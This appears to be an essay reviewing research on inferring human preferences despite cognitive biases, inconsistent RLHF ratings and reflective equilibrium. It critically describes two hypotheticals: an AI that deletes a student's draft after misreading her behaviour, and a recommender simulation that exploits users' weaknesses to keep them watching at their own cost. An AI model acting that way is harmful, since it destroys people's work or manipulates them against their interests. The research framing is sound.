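In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) turned this kind of reasoning into a program. Their agents walk through a gridworld, a small map of squares, to find somewhere to eat. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. One agent, Alice, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut shop just before she arrives, and goes in. This makes little sense whatever she prefers, because she stopped short of the café and could have reached the other donut shop sooner.

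Hyperbolic discounting explains her walk if she is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee her change of mind. She prefers the café from a distance but the donuts up close. A sophisticated agent called Beth has similar tastes but knows her weakness, and takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. Her detour is evidence of inconsistency, because a consistent planner has no reason to walk further to avoid an option.

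The program describes an agent by how much she likes each restaurant, what she believes about which ones are open, how steeply she discounts, how random her choices are, and whether she is naive, is sophisticated or does not discount at all. For each combination of these, it calculates the probability of the observed walk and multiplies it by the combination's prior probability. It then scales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. In Alice's case, the most probable explanations are that she acts almost at random or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

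If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's detour is that she was heading there without knowing it was shut, and settled for the café when she found out. The program keeps both explanations and weighs them. It can't infer that Beth hates good food and chooses the actions that serve her preferences worst, because no setting of the five quantities describes such a person. This restriction is how the method avoids the impossibility theorem.

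In the most informative test, an agent eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. A program that doesn't model temptation infers that she prefers donuts. The full program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, or higher if the researchers assign a lower prior probability to very random behaviour. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

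This agreement is weaker than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points either way, so the true split could be even. The two figures also measure different things, the share of people who gave an answer and a program's confidence in that answer. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 120 people had seen the agent walk efficiently to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of one like Beth's. Without that background, false beliefs or plain tastes appeared more often in both people's explanations and the program's.

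The experiments could only compare the program's answers with people's judgments, since an imaginary diner has no real tastes to check. The results therefore suggest that the program makes assumptions similar to those people make about one another. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard of correctness as a priority for further work.

### Learning the planner from data

A program like this can only find errors that somebody thought to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself, whatever errors it contained. They used a neural network that takes a map and a set of goals and outputs a policy. If the goals are known, training adjusts the network until its policies match the observed ones, which teaches it how the person plans. Training can instead adjust the goals if the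 planner is known.

The researchers assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. It is also not enough, because it still allows the mirror-image account, with goals and planning both reversed. They therefore add one of two further assumptions, each with its own method:

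- The observer knows the person's goals on some tasks. The network learns the planner from 7,000 of these and then infers the goals on 1,000 others.
- The person is close to a perfect planner. The network first learns to imitate simulated perfect planners, and then adjusts the planner and the goals together to fit the observed behaviour.

They tested both methods on simulated people who made various errors in 14-by-14 gridworlds. They scored each method by having a perfect planner pursue the inferred goals and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward it collected. For comparison, they trained the same network to assume either perfect planning or Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random but not systematic error.

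| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume random error only | Learn planner from known goals | Learn planner, starting near perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Perfect planner | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Random error only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Naive discounter with random error | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
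| Overconfident, with random error | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, and it avoided the worst failures. But the network only approximates a planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with a nearly exact calculation for the perfect planner, the score rose to 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the method that learns from known goals. They concluded that the approximation lowered the score more than learning the planner raised it. Better networks could reduce that loss, but the method would still need the two assumptions.

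One of their checks shows how much the method depends on assuming near-perfect planning. When they skipped the initial training on perfect planners and trained the network to learn the planner and the goals together from scratch, acting on the inferred goals earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. Yet this version predicted behaviour better, getting 72.4% of a perfect planner's actions right on new maps, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training. Its planner and goals fitted the behaviour well but were nearly useless as an account of what the person wanted, which is possible according to the theorem. A developer who chose between the two versions by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worse at inferring goals.

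### Why a known error can reveal more than rational behaviour

It is natural to think of bias as static that hides a person's goals. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can make the goals easier to see, provided that the observer knows what the bias is. They started from the Bellman update, the calculation at the heart of perfect planning. To find the value of a position, the planner considers each available action, adds its immediate reward to the value of wherever it might lead, weighted by the chances and reduced a little for delay, and keeps the highest total:

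$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

Repeating this calculation for every position until the numbers stop changing gives the best policy. Changing one part of the calculation produces a planner that makes a particular error.

| Part of the calculation | Change | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the highest total | Choose better actions more often, but not always | Random mistakes |
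| The chances | Exaggerate likely outcomes, or good or bad ones | Illusion of control, optimism, pessimism |
| The rewards | Shrink large amounts and weigh losses more heavily | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
| Adding present and future rewards | Count mainly the most intense moment | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
| The reduction for delay | Look only a few steps ahead, or discount steeply | Short-sightedness, hyperbolic discounting |

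The researchers simulated people making each type of error on small random problems, and gave the observer the correct model of the error. With enough data, the observer inferred goals better from these simulated people than from a perfect planner, for at least one setting of every type of error except loss aversion.

A driving simulation shows why. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and an observer tries to infer which of four weights she gives to keeping up her speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer can learn almost nothing about it from her behaviour. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she goes off the road to overtake the car in front. After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer's probability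 for the true weight was still about 25%. Watching the driver who planned three steps ahead raised it to about 50%, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose Ruth can have soup or nothing, and soup is worth 1, 2 or 3 points to her. If she is perfectly rational, she takes the soup every time, whichever value is true. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she takes it about 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who watches for long enough can tell how much she likes it. Chan and colleagues prove that the difference in how much the two kinds of behaviour reveal can be arbitrarily large. In some problems, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

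The comparison is with an observer who knows the error exactly. In the soup example, an observer who misjudged how randomly Ruth chooses would infer the wrong strength of preference from the same percentages.

### When the model of the error is wrong

Shah and colleagues found that when a simulated person made random mistakes and the observer assumed perfect planning, the inferred goals earned only 8.5% of the possible reward. This is probably because an observer who allows for no mistakes has to treat each one as deliberate. Assuming random error in a person who made none did less harm, and the inferred goals still earned 73.9%.

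Assuming the wrong systematic error in a person's behaviour can be worse than making an inaccurate estimate, because it can lead an AI system to do something absurd. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

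Chan and colleagues found that treating a person's systematic errors as random could make inference worse than keeping an initial guess without observing the person. But in many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of error did better than one who assumed random error, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was also better than ignoring short-sightedness.

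Whether an approximate model is good enough depends on the standard it has to meet. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that when actions vary continuously, as steering does, then for any set of observations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by as little as one likes but whose goals the observer gets badly wrong. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

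They then rule out such cases with an assumption about how choices respond to rewards. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes vanilla less attractive to someone, raising it further must not make vanilla more attractive again. Under this assumption, called log-concavity, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model:

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

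The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones. On the right, D measures how far the person's real policy π\* departs from the assumed one, averaged over the situations she gets into, and c is a constant that is larger when her choices are more sensitive to her goals. Halving D halves the bound, so research into human error should gradually make the inferred rewards more accurate.

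Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed they were experts could put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers changed the observer's model of the player in steps, from a nearly perfect pilot to an imitation of the actual players, and the observer's estimate improved as the model became more accurate.

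The bound assumes that enough data would identify the true reward, which conflicts with the theorem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a stricter test, whether the inferred reward is guaranteed to have the same best policy as the true one, and reaches a less hopeful conclusion. For a wide class of standard models, there is no such guarantee if the observer assumes the wrong discount rate or is wrong about where actions lead. This result is compatible with the bound, since a small error in the reward can still lead to the wrong choice when two options are nearly equal.

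### When the model is right and the goal stays hidden

Even a correct model of the error may not be enough to remove it. In an example by Skalse and Abate, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 considers joining a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising at the next step is worth −16, the benefits one step later are worth 30, and going home is worth 0. Before she joins, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

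Her next action depends on more than the discount formula. A naive person joins but then goes home, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never joins. A third type, which the researchers call resolute, keeps to her original plan and exercises. An observer has to decide which type describes her. A helper also has to decide which of her conflicting preferences to serve, which the formula doesn't determine.

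Suppose the observer knows that the person is naive and knows her discounting exactly. Her tastes could still differ from those in the first case. She might enjoy owning the membership card, at a value of 1 point, while exercise is unpleasant by only 1.5 points and brings later benefits worth only 1. After she joins, exercise is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1 to her. At the outset, joining is still worth 1, but now only because of the card. Each option therefore has the same value when she chooses as it did in the first case, so she behaves identically, even in how often she slips.

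A helper correcting for impatience should encourage the first woman to exercise and leave the second alone, because without discounting, exercise leaves the first woman 14 points better off once she has joined and the second woman half a point worse off. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment that has a fixed end, however much data the observer collects there. Watching the woman in a different situation could help. For instance, if someone offered her the card without the gym, only the second woman would want it.

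New settings can thus be useful once the form of the planner is known. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use them to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. If Ruth leaves the last slice of cake for Tom, she may dislike cake or she may be kind. Seeing her at lunch with someone who never eats cake helps to show which. In their model, a person's total reward is her own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others in the group. At λ = 1 she cares about them as much as about herself, at 0 she ignores them, and at −1 she wants to harm them as much as to benefit herself. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing people in sufficiently different groups reveals their own rewards, up to a constant.

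The result requires each person to have the same λ towards everybody, an assumption the researchers make for simplicity and say could be relaxed. This is the crucial assumption for social bias, because a manager who cares more about the men on his team than the women has a different λ for each group. The simple model would have to explain his behaviour in some other way, perhaps by his own tastes.

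### Beyond gridworlds

Most of this evidence comes from simulated people in small artificial worlds. Simulation is hard to avoid, Chan and colleagues explain, because experimenters must already know someone's real goals to check whether a method has found them, and learning those goals would require assumptions about the person's biases. Lunar Lander avoids this problem because the game sets the goal, but nobody can set a person's goal when she chooses a career or says which of two chatbot answers she prefers.

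Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved closer to such judgements. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies raters who compare examples of an agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot can take a short path along a ledge or a longer one across a field. A rater who thinks the robot will never stumble may prefer the ledge, and a clumsy robot that learns from her will fall. In an experiment, the researchers used priming to change people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, and their preferences changed as a result. Evans and colleagues had modelled the same problem of false beliefs, but this study used real people and the kind of comparison that developers use in RLHF.

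Other researchers are refining the model of the person. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds attention to the model and draws on the theory that people plan as well as they can with limited mental resources. On this theory, many biases are shortcuts that save effort, so a single description of the limits might account for several of them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) draws on psychological research into how people choose between decision strategies. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies the approach to chatbot training by varying, from one response to the next, how rational the learner assumes a rater to be.

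These projects replace the diner in a gridworld with people who make judgements. This is progress, but it makes success harder to check. An experimenter can show that priming changed a rater's preference, and can often identify which belief was false. But estimating what the rater would have preferred without any error again requires a model of how the rater errs.

### What a system could do with a list of weaknesses

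If these methods succeed, a system will learn both what people value and where they go wrong, and the exploitation that Gorman and Armstrong warn of depends on the second. A system that has learned only people's weaknesses can get something from people without giving them anything in return, whereas one that has learned only their values has to offer them something they value.

They illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day out of 1,000 and aims to have the user watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five to her irrationalities, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. The chance that she finishes the video is

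$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ<sub>R</sub> is the distance between the video and her preferences and Δ<sub>p</sub> the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. She gains only from the match with her preferences. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>² to her, compared with zero for doing something else.

Suppose one video suits her well but has few tricks, with Δ<sub>R</sub>² = 0.05 and Δ<sub>p</sub>² = 0.6. She would finish it 52% of the time and gain 5 points. Another suits her less but exploits her weaknesses, with Δ<sub>R</sub>² = 0.2 and Δ<sub>p</sub>² = 0.1. The service recommends this second video, which she would finish 74% of the time and lose 10 points.

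Averaged over 150 simulated users, a service that had full information about them got them to finish the video about 77% of the time and left them worse off, at about −2.4 points. One that always chose the video they would most prefer got them to finish only about 46% of the time but left them better off, at about +3. Two other services started with half the information each, one with only users' preferences and the other with only their irrationalities. They held users' attention equally well, but the one with preferences did less harm. Its recommendations got worse for users as it inferred their weaknesses from what they watched.

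The figures depend on the design of the simulation, in which tricks never benefit the user and the service is designed only to maximise finished videos. That aim causes much of the harm, since a service designed to satisfy the user could use the same knowledge to avoid tempting her. Gorman and Armstrong are concerned with systems that do not yet have the right aim, including those still in development. Developers are unlikely to write down every assumption needed to infer human values at the first attempt. Until they finish adjusting those assumptions, the system will pursue a different aim while it learns how people can be influenced.

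Gorman and Armstrong recommend that systems learn values directly, rather than first learning biases in order to deduce values from behaviour. That advice is hard to apply to the methods in this section, because they infer a person's values using a model of her errors. Evans and colleagues' program, for example, estimates both how steeply Alice discounts the future and how much she likes the café, and a donut chain could use the discounting estimate to decide where to open its next shop.

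## The view that many human answers express no settled value

Every method for modelling human error assumes that the person has a settled value, which the error distorts. In Ruth's case, the value would be a liking for fruit or cake, and the error would be the impatience that distorts her choices. Some critics doubt that such a value always exists. People may form many of their judgements while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, and some of their habits may not divide into a goal and an error. In those cases, a system that tried to correct for error would have no underlying value to recover.

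### Habits that are neither bias nor preference

In a story that may not be true, students decide to train their psychology professor, who paces as he lectures. They look interested when he moves to the left and bored when he moves to the right. By the end of term he lectures entirely from the front left corner, and he is surprised when they ask him why. He may be biased towards the left, or he may want attentive students and have learned, without noticing, how to get them. If he still stands there next term, in front of a class that doesn't care where he stands, the preference seems to have become a bias, even though he hasn't changed.

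The story suggests that a value consists of a person's beliefs, ways of deciding and surroundings taken together, so changing any of these produces a different value. This is a stronger claim than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because it implies that there is sometimes no right division between goals and errors for an observer to find.

A general rule for sorting such cases is hard to find. People could judge a habit by what it evolved to achieve or by whether they enjoy it, but they switch between the two. Few regard contraception as a mistake, though sexual desire evolved because it led to children. Yet many regard a craving for sugar as a weakness, because it no longer helps them eat well, as it evolved to do. These judgments seem to come from other values they already hold, such as health.

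One reply is that someone can value sweetness but value health more. This works for sugar, but the professor is a harder case. The students could tell him what they did and ask whether he wants to stay in his corner. His answer would be a new judgement based on what he had just learned, so no recording of his lectures contains it. The argument does not apply to many ordinary biases, however, because there is little reason to call a habit a preference if it distorts judgement in the same direction across many unrelated subjects.

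### When there is no ranking to find

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether people have a complete mental ranking of options. They start from the limits of human thinking and suggest that a system should consider only errors that fit resource rationality, the theory that many biases are shortcuts to save effort.

This would exclude the planner who seeks out the worst option, since doing so saves no effort. But it relies on the normative assumption that people are trying to choose well. It is also only a partial answer, because it explains how people fall short of their preferences but doesn't address whether they have any.

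In some choices, people's answers may express no settled value. Tan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better. The two aren't equally good either, because if they were, an extra £100 a year in the second country would make it the better option, and it plainly wouldn't. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A reward function cannot represent one, because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If a rating screen offers only two buttons, the rater has to press one, and her click counts as a preference in training the reward model. Tan and colleagues propose giving each option several numbers, or a range, to represent the gap.

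They also argue that people form preferences only after judging the options by concepts such as honesty or kindness and, where they can, weighing these judgements against each other. Suppose a rater compares a blunt review of a bad poem with a gentle one. She may pick the blunt review on Monday and the gentle one on Tuesday, even though her concern for honesty and kindness has not changed, because she has no fixed way to weigh one against the other. A reward model trained on her choices would learn a fixed weighting that she never adopted.

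### Four kinds of rating

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined the ratings that developers use for RLHF, looking for answers that express no settled value. Their paper, from the machine-learning conference ICML, draws on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked at different times, correlated only weakly. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. With a constructed preference, the person does form a judgement while answering, but the question's wording and context shape it.

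Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. The examples below come from PRISM, an open dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In each example, the same person scored the same answer more than once.

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task requires an answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
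| Constructed preference | A judgement formed from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

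To tell these apart, the researchers recommend four consistency tests. Developers can repeat a question later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or check whether a rater takes a similar position on related questions. For the first test, with scores out of 100, a rater's consistency is the share of repeated items on which her two scores are close:

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,t_1) - r_a(x,t_2)| \leq 15\,\big]$$

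Here X is the set of repeated items, r is rater a's score at each of two times, and the bracket equals 1 if the scores differ by at most 15 points and 0 otherwise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Each rater would then have to rate roughly 190 to 400 items, which is a lot of work for a large project.

They accept that where one answer to a prompt is clearly better than another, raters probably have stable preferences and that averaging recovers them. Their concern is about RLHF ratings on matters that involve values, such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support. The greeting in the table is uncontroversial, but it doesn't contradict this, because scoring a single answer is a different task from comparing two. Someone may not know whether a decent greeting deserves 50 or 100 and still prefer it to an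 insult every time.

### The same question twice

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical answers to an identical prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent cases, these figures cannot show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

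The classification also depends on the researchers' own view of what people could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because they could think of no preference that might apply to them. But PRISM's raters score answers within whole conversations, so a greeting that works well as an opening could be a useless reply later on.

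The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced it, the raters were all based in the United States and the prompts were in English. Ghafouri and colleagues examined seven pairs of similar prompts that the same 100 people had rated. They judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words, but 16.7% of the paired ratings in those three pairs still differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

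In the other four pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly worse. In 7.9% of the ratings of these pairs, the rater scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. The paper also calls 240 of all 673 paired ratings, or 36%, inconsistent because the two scores were at least 15 points apart. But in about 106 of those, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered worse. Their stricter count of 78, or 11.6%, is a better measure of inconsistency.

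Averaging over raters removes only some of these swings. In a pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave answers more than 30 points apart, but the two averages were 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 80 and 65. The wording shifted the whole group, so adding more raters of the same kind would not have removed its effect.

### Strict and lenient raters

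Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another way to measure how consistent each rater was overall. They had three language models assign the prompts to 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of her scores, a measure of how widely they spread. They then divided it by the average variance of equally large groups drawn at random from all her ratings:

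$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{rater } a\text{'s scores on theme } t)}{E[\text{Var}(\text{random group of } a\text{'s scores})]}$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most raters averaged below 1, so their answers had some structure. But the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

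The researchers also simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13 points. But the 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves had given equally many ratings, dropping one would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6% may also include reversals that occurred when only the less consistent half voted. The paper's appendix lists 11 of these, in addition to 17 when only the more consistent half voted. The 18.6% fits the 17 alone if there were about 91 prompts, and the combined 28 if there were about 150.

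The direction of the effect matters more than its exact size. The less consistent raters were also more lenient, so a developer who drops them makes the average verdict stricter and changes what a chatbot learns to refuse. If these raters had erred towards strictness as often as towards leniency, their errors would have cancelled out in a large enough sample, and dropping them would not have changed the average.

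Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements make the verdicts more permissive. Random guessing could also produce this pattern, because random scores on a 100-point scale average 50. If a rater's considered ratings average 70 but she guesses a quarter of the time, her average falls to 65 and she appears more lenient than she is. Guessing would also raise her scores for harmless prompts, whereas leniency would not. Comparing the two halves on harmless prompts would therefore help to distinguish these explanations.

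A more serious problem is that a rater who draws careful distinctions can look inconsistent by this ratio. Suppose two people rate five prompts about self-injury, three asking how to recognise or avoid the danger and two asking for methods. The first person objects to the whole subject and scores them 95, 100, 90, 100 and 95, a variance of 14. The second scores the three safety prompts 20, 30 and 30 and the two requests for methods 80 and 90, a variance of 840. If random groups of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.01 and 0.84. A developer who kept only the more consistent rater would discard the one who judged the prompts by their purpose.

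Dropping inconsistent raters can therefore favour some people's values over others'. It would probably not remove a recognisable group, since the raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. But it can still remove a moral outlook from a dataset, even if the people who hold it have nothing else in common. The researchers acknowledge that it is unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

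### A missing value or a poor measurement

Asking people to choose between the same two options more than once avoids the problems of scales and themes. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

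On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from theirs about 34–38% of the time over the six to ten showings. Most participants therefore had some stable basis for their answers, even on an unfamiliar moral question. They changed their answers more often when a comparison was difficult for them, but this doesn't show that they lacked a view, because a person with fixed values who sometimes makes mistakes would also be least consistent when the options seemed nearly equal.

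Some people's reasons did seem to change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features over time. They may have been tired and started taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but can't tell the two apart from the choices alone. People who took longer over the repeated comparisons were also slightly less stable, so long deliberation is not a reliable sign of a settled view. This weakens the case for Tan and colleagues' proposal to give more weight to choices made after longer thought.

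Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons, but an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows why those reasons need checking too. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and then justified some of their choices. In four trials each, the experiment presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

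The swap came after the choice, so the experiment shows that people are unreliable when they describe their own choices, but the choices themselves may have been sound. Some justifications referred to the answer the person had actually picked, without mentioning the swap. The participants were also judging short texts on subjects they may never have thought about, and had little reason to remember their verdicts.

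A rater who answers inconsistently may have a weak preference rather than none. If she picks answer A three times in four, the Bradley-Terry model scores A about 1.1 points higher than the alternative, and training on that difference is defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But she would also pick A 75% of the time if she always chose it under three wordings of the question and never under a fourth, and a model that learned only the average would miss the effect of wording. Asking her each wording several times would show whether she has a weak preference or one that depends on the wording.

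Carelessness explains part of the inconsistency, but probably not all of it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varies with the wording and the topic. There is good evidence that a single rating on a difficult question is often a poor measure of what someone values. The evidence that the person has no settled value is much weaker, because a vague scale or an ambiguous question can produce the same inconsistency.

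### Consistent prejudice

Consistency does not prove that a judgement is sound either. A rater who always marks down stories about female carpenters, whatever the wording, will do well on all four tests. Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme would class his ratings as genuine preferences, which is correct in their sense because he really holds the attitude. A filter that drops inconsistent raters would keep him but might drop someone who is trying to overcome the same prejudice and succeeds only on some days.

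The tests also don't detect when raters understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in values, though they might agree if the question were clearer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or checking statistically whether the same question works differently in different groups.

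A rewording test could expose the prejudiced rater if the developer changed only the carpenter's sex in the story. The rater would then give different scores to two versions that should get the same score. But the developer has to decide beforehand that the carpenter's sex should make no difference, just as Ghafouri and colleagues decided that a victim's age should affect a harm rating and a change of technical vocabulary should not.

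## Universal values or local ones

Many people would agree that a rater should score a story the same whether the carpenter in it is a man or a woman. But some communities reserve certain trades for men and think this is right, and their raters would say that a developer who corrects for this view in their scores is treating a value as an error. The developer could apply her own standard everywhere or let each community set its own. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether learning from people could yield a standard for everyone, and about what would make that standard the right one.

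### Three meanings of "universal"

Someone who calls a value universal may mean that people everywhere share it, or that AI models converge on it no matter which people they learn from. Or they may mean that it is correct, so that anyone who rejects it is mistaken.

People might share a value, models might converge on it, and it might be correct, but none of these implies the others. Slavery would still have been wrong even if every society had once accepted it. A hundred models trained on the same American websites might converge on values that most people do not hold. A value can also be correct when hardly anyone holds it. Surveys can show whether people share a value, and experiments can show whether models converge on it, but showing that it is correct also requires a normative assumption.

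People can also use the same word for different values. When Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI in 2019, they found that five principles recurred, including privacy, transparency and fairness. But the guidelines differed over what the principles meant and whom they applied to. A hiring tool that judges every applicant by the same rule may seem fair to someone who cares about procedure but unfair to someone who cares about who gets the jobs.

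### Reflective equilibrium

Idealisation is one way to look for a common standard. It means correcting people's errors and asking what they would then want. On this view, the father who stays up watching television values what he would choose if he were rested and thinking about the morning, and his bias is whatever leads him to choose otherwise.

The political philosopher John Rawls described the best-known procedure of this kind, reflective equilibrium, in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains how it works. To follow it, the manager who shortlists men over women with better records would start from his considered judgements, the ones he makes when he is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain. He would leave out a verdict he reached while annoyed with an applicant. He may still believe that nobody should lose a job over religion, and that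 mothers of young children are a poor choice for demanding posts.

He then looks for principles that would explain these judgements. "Consider only how well a person will do the work" explains his judgement about religion, but it conflicts with his judgement about mothers if their work is just as good. He may give up the judgement or amend the principle, since neither automatically takes priority. Before settling, he should consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. He might notice that he has never asked a father about his children. He reaches equilibrium when his principles and judgements agree, and he may lose it again when he meets a new case. Rawls called this the wide version of the method. A narrow version only makes a person's initial opinions consistent, so it would leave most prejudices in place.

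Even wide reflective equilibrium depends on what the manager finds convincing. He could coherently decide that employers may use anything that predicts how long a person will stay, apply this to fathers too, and go on rejecting mothers because more of them have left in the past. Critics have pointed out that someone could begin with a confident judgement that killing at random is a duty. Defenders compare such a person to a scientist who starts out believing in creationism and reaches unreasonable findings by an apparently sound procedure. The comparison is fair, but it implies that equilibrium alone does not show that a view is free of error.

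The rules about which judgements to start from can also do harm. Rawls would discard judgements that a person makes with little confidence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone with far-right commitments may feel only a faint pull towards equality, and this rule would discard the judgements that might have changed his mind. Reflection doesn't reliably remove cognitive bias either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of moral cases swayed professional philosophers, and that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect.

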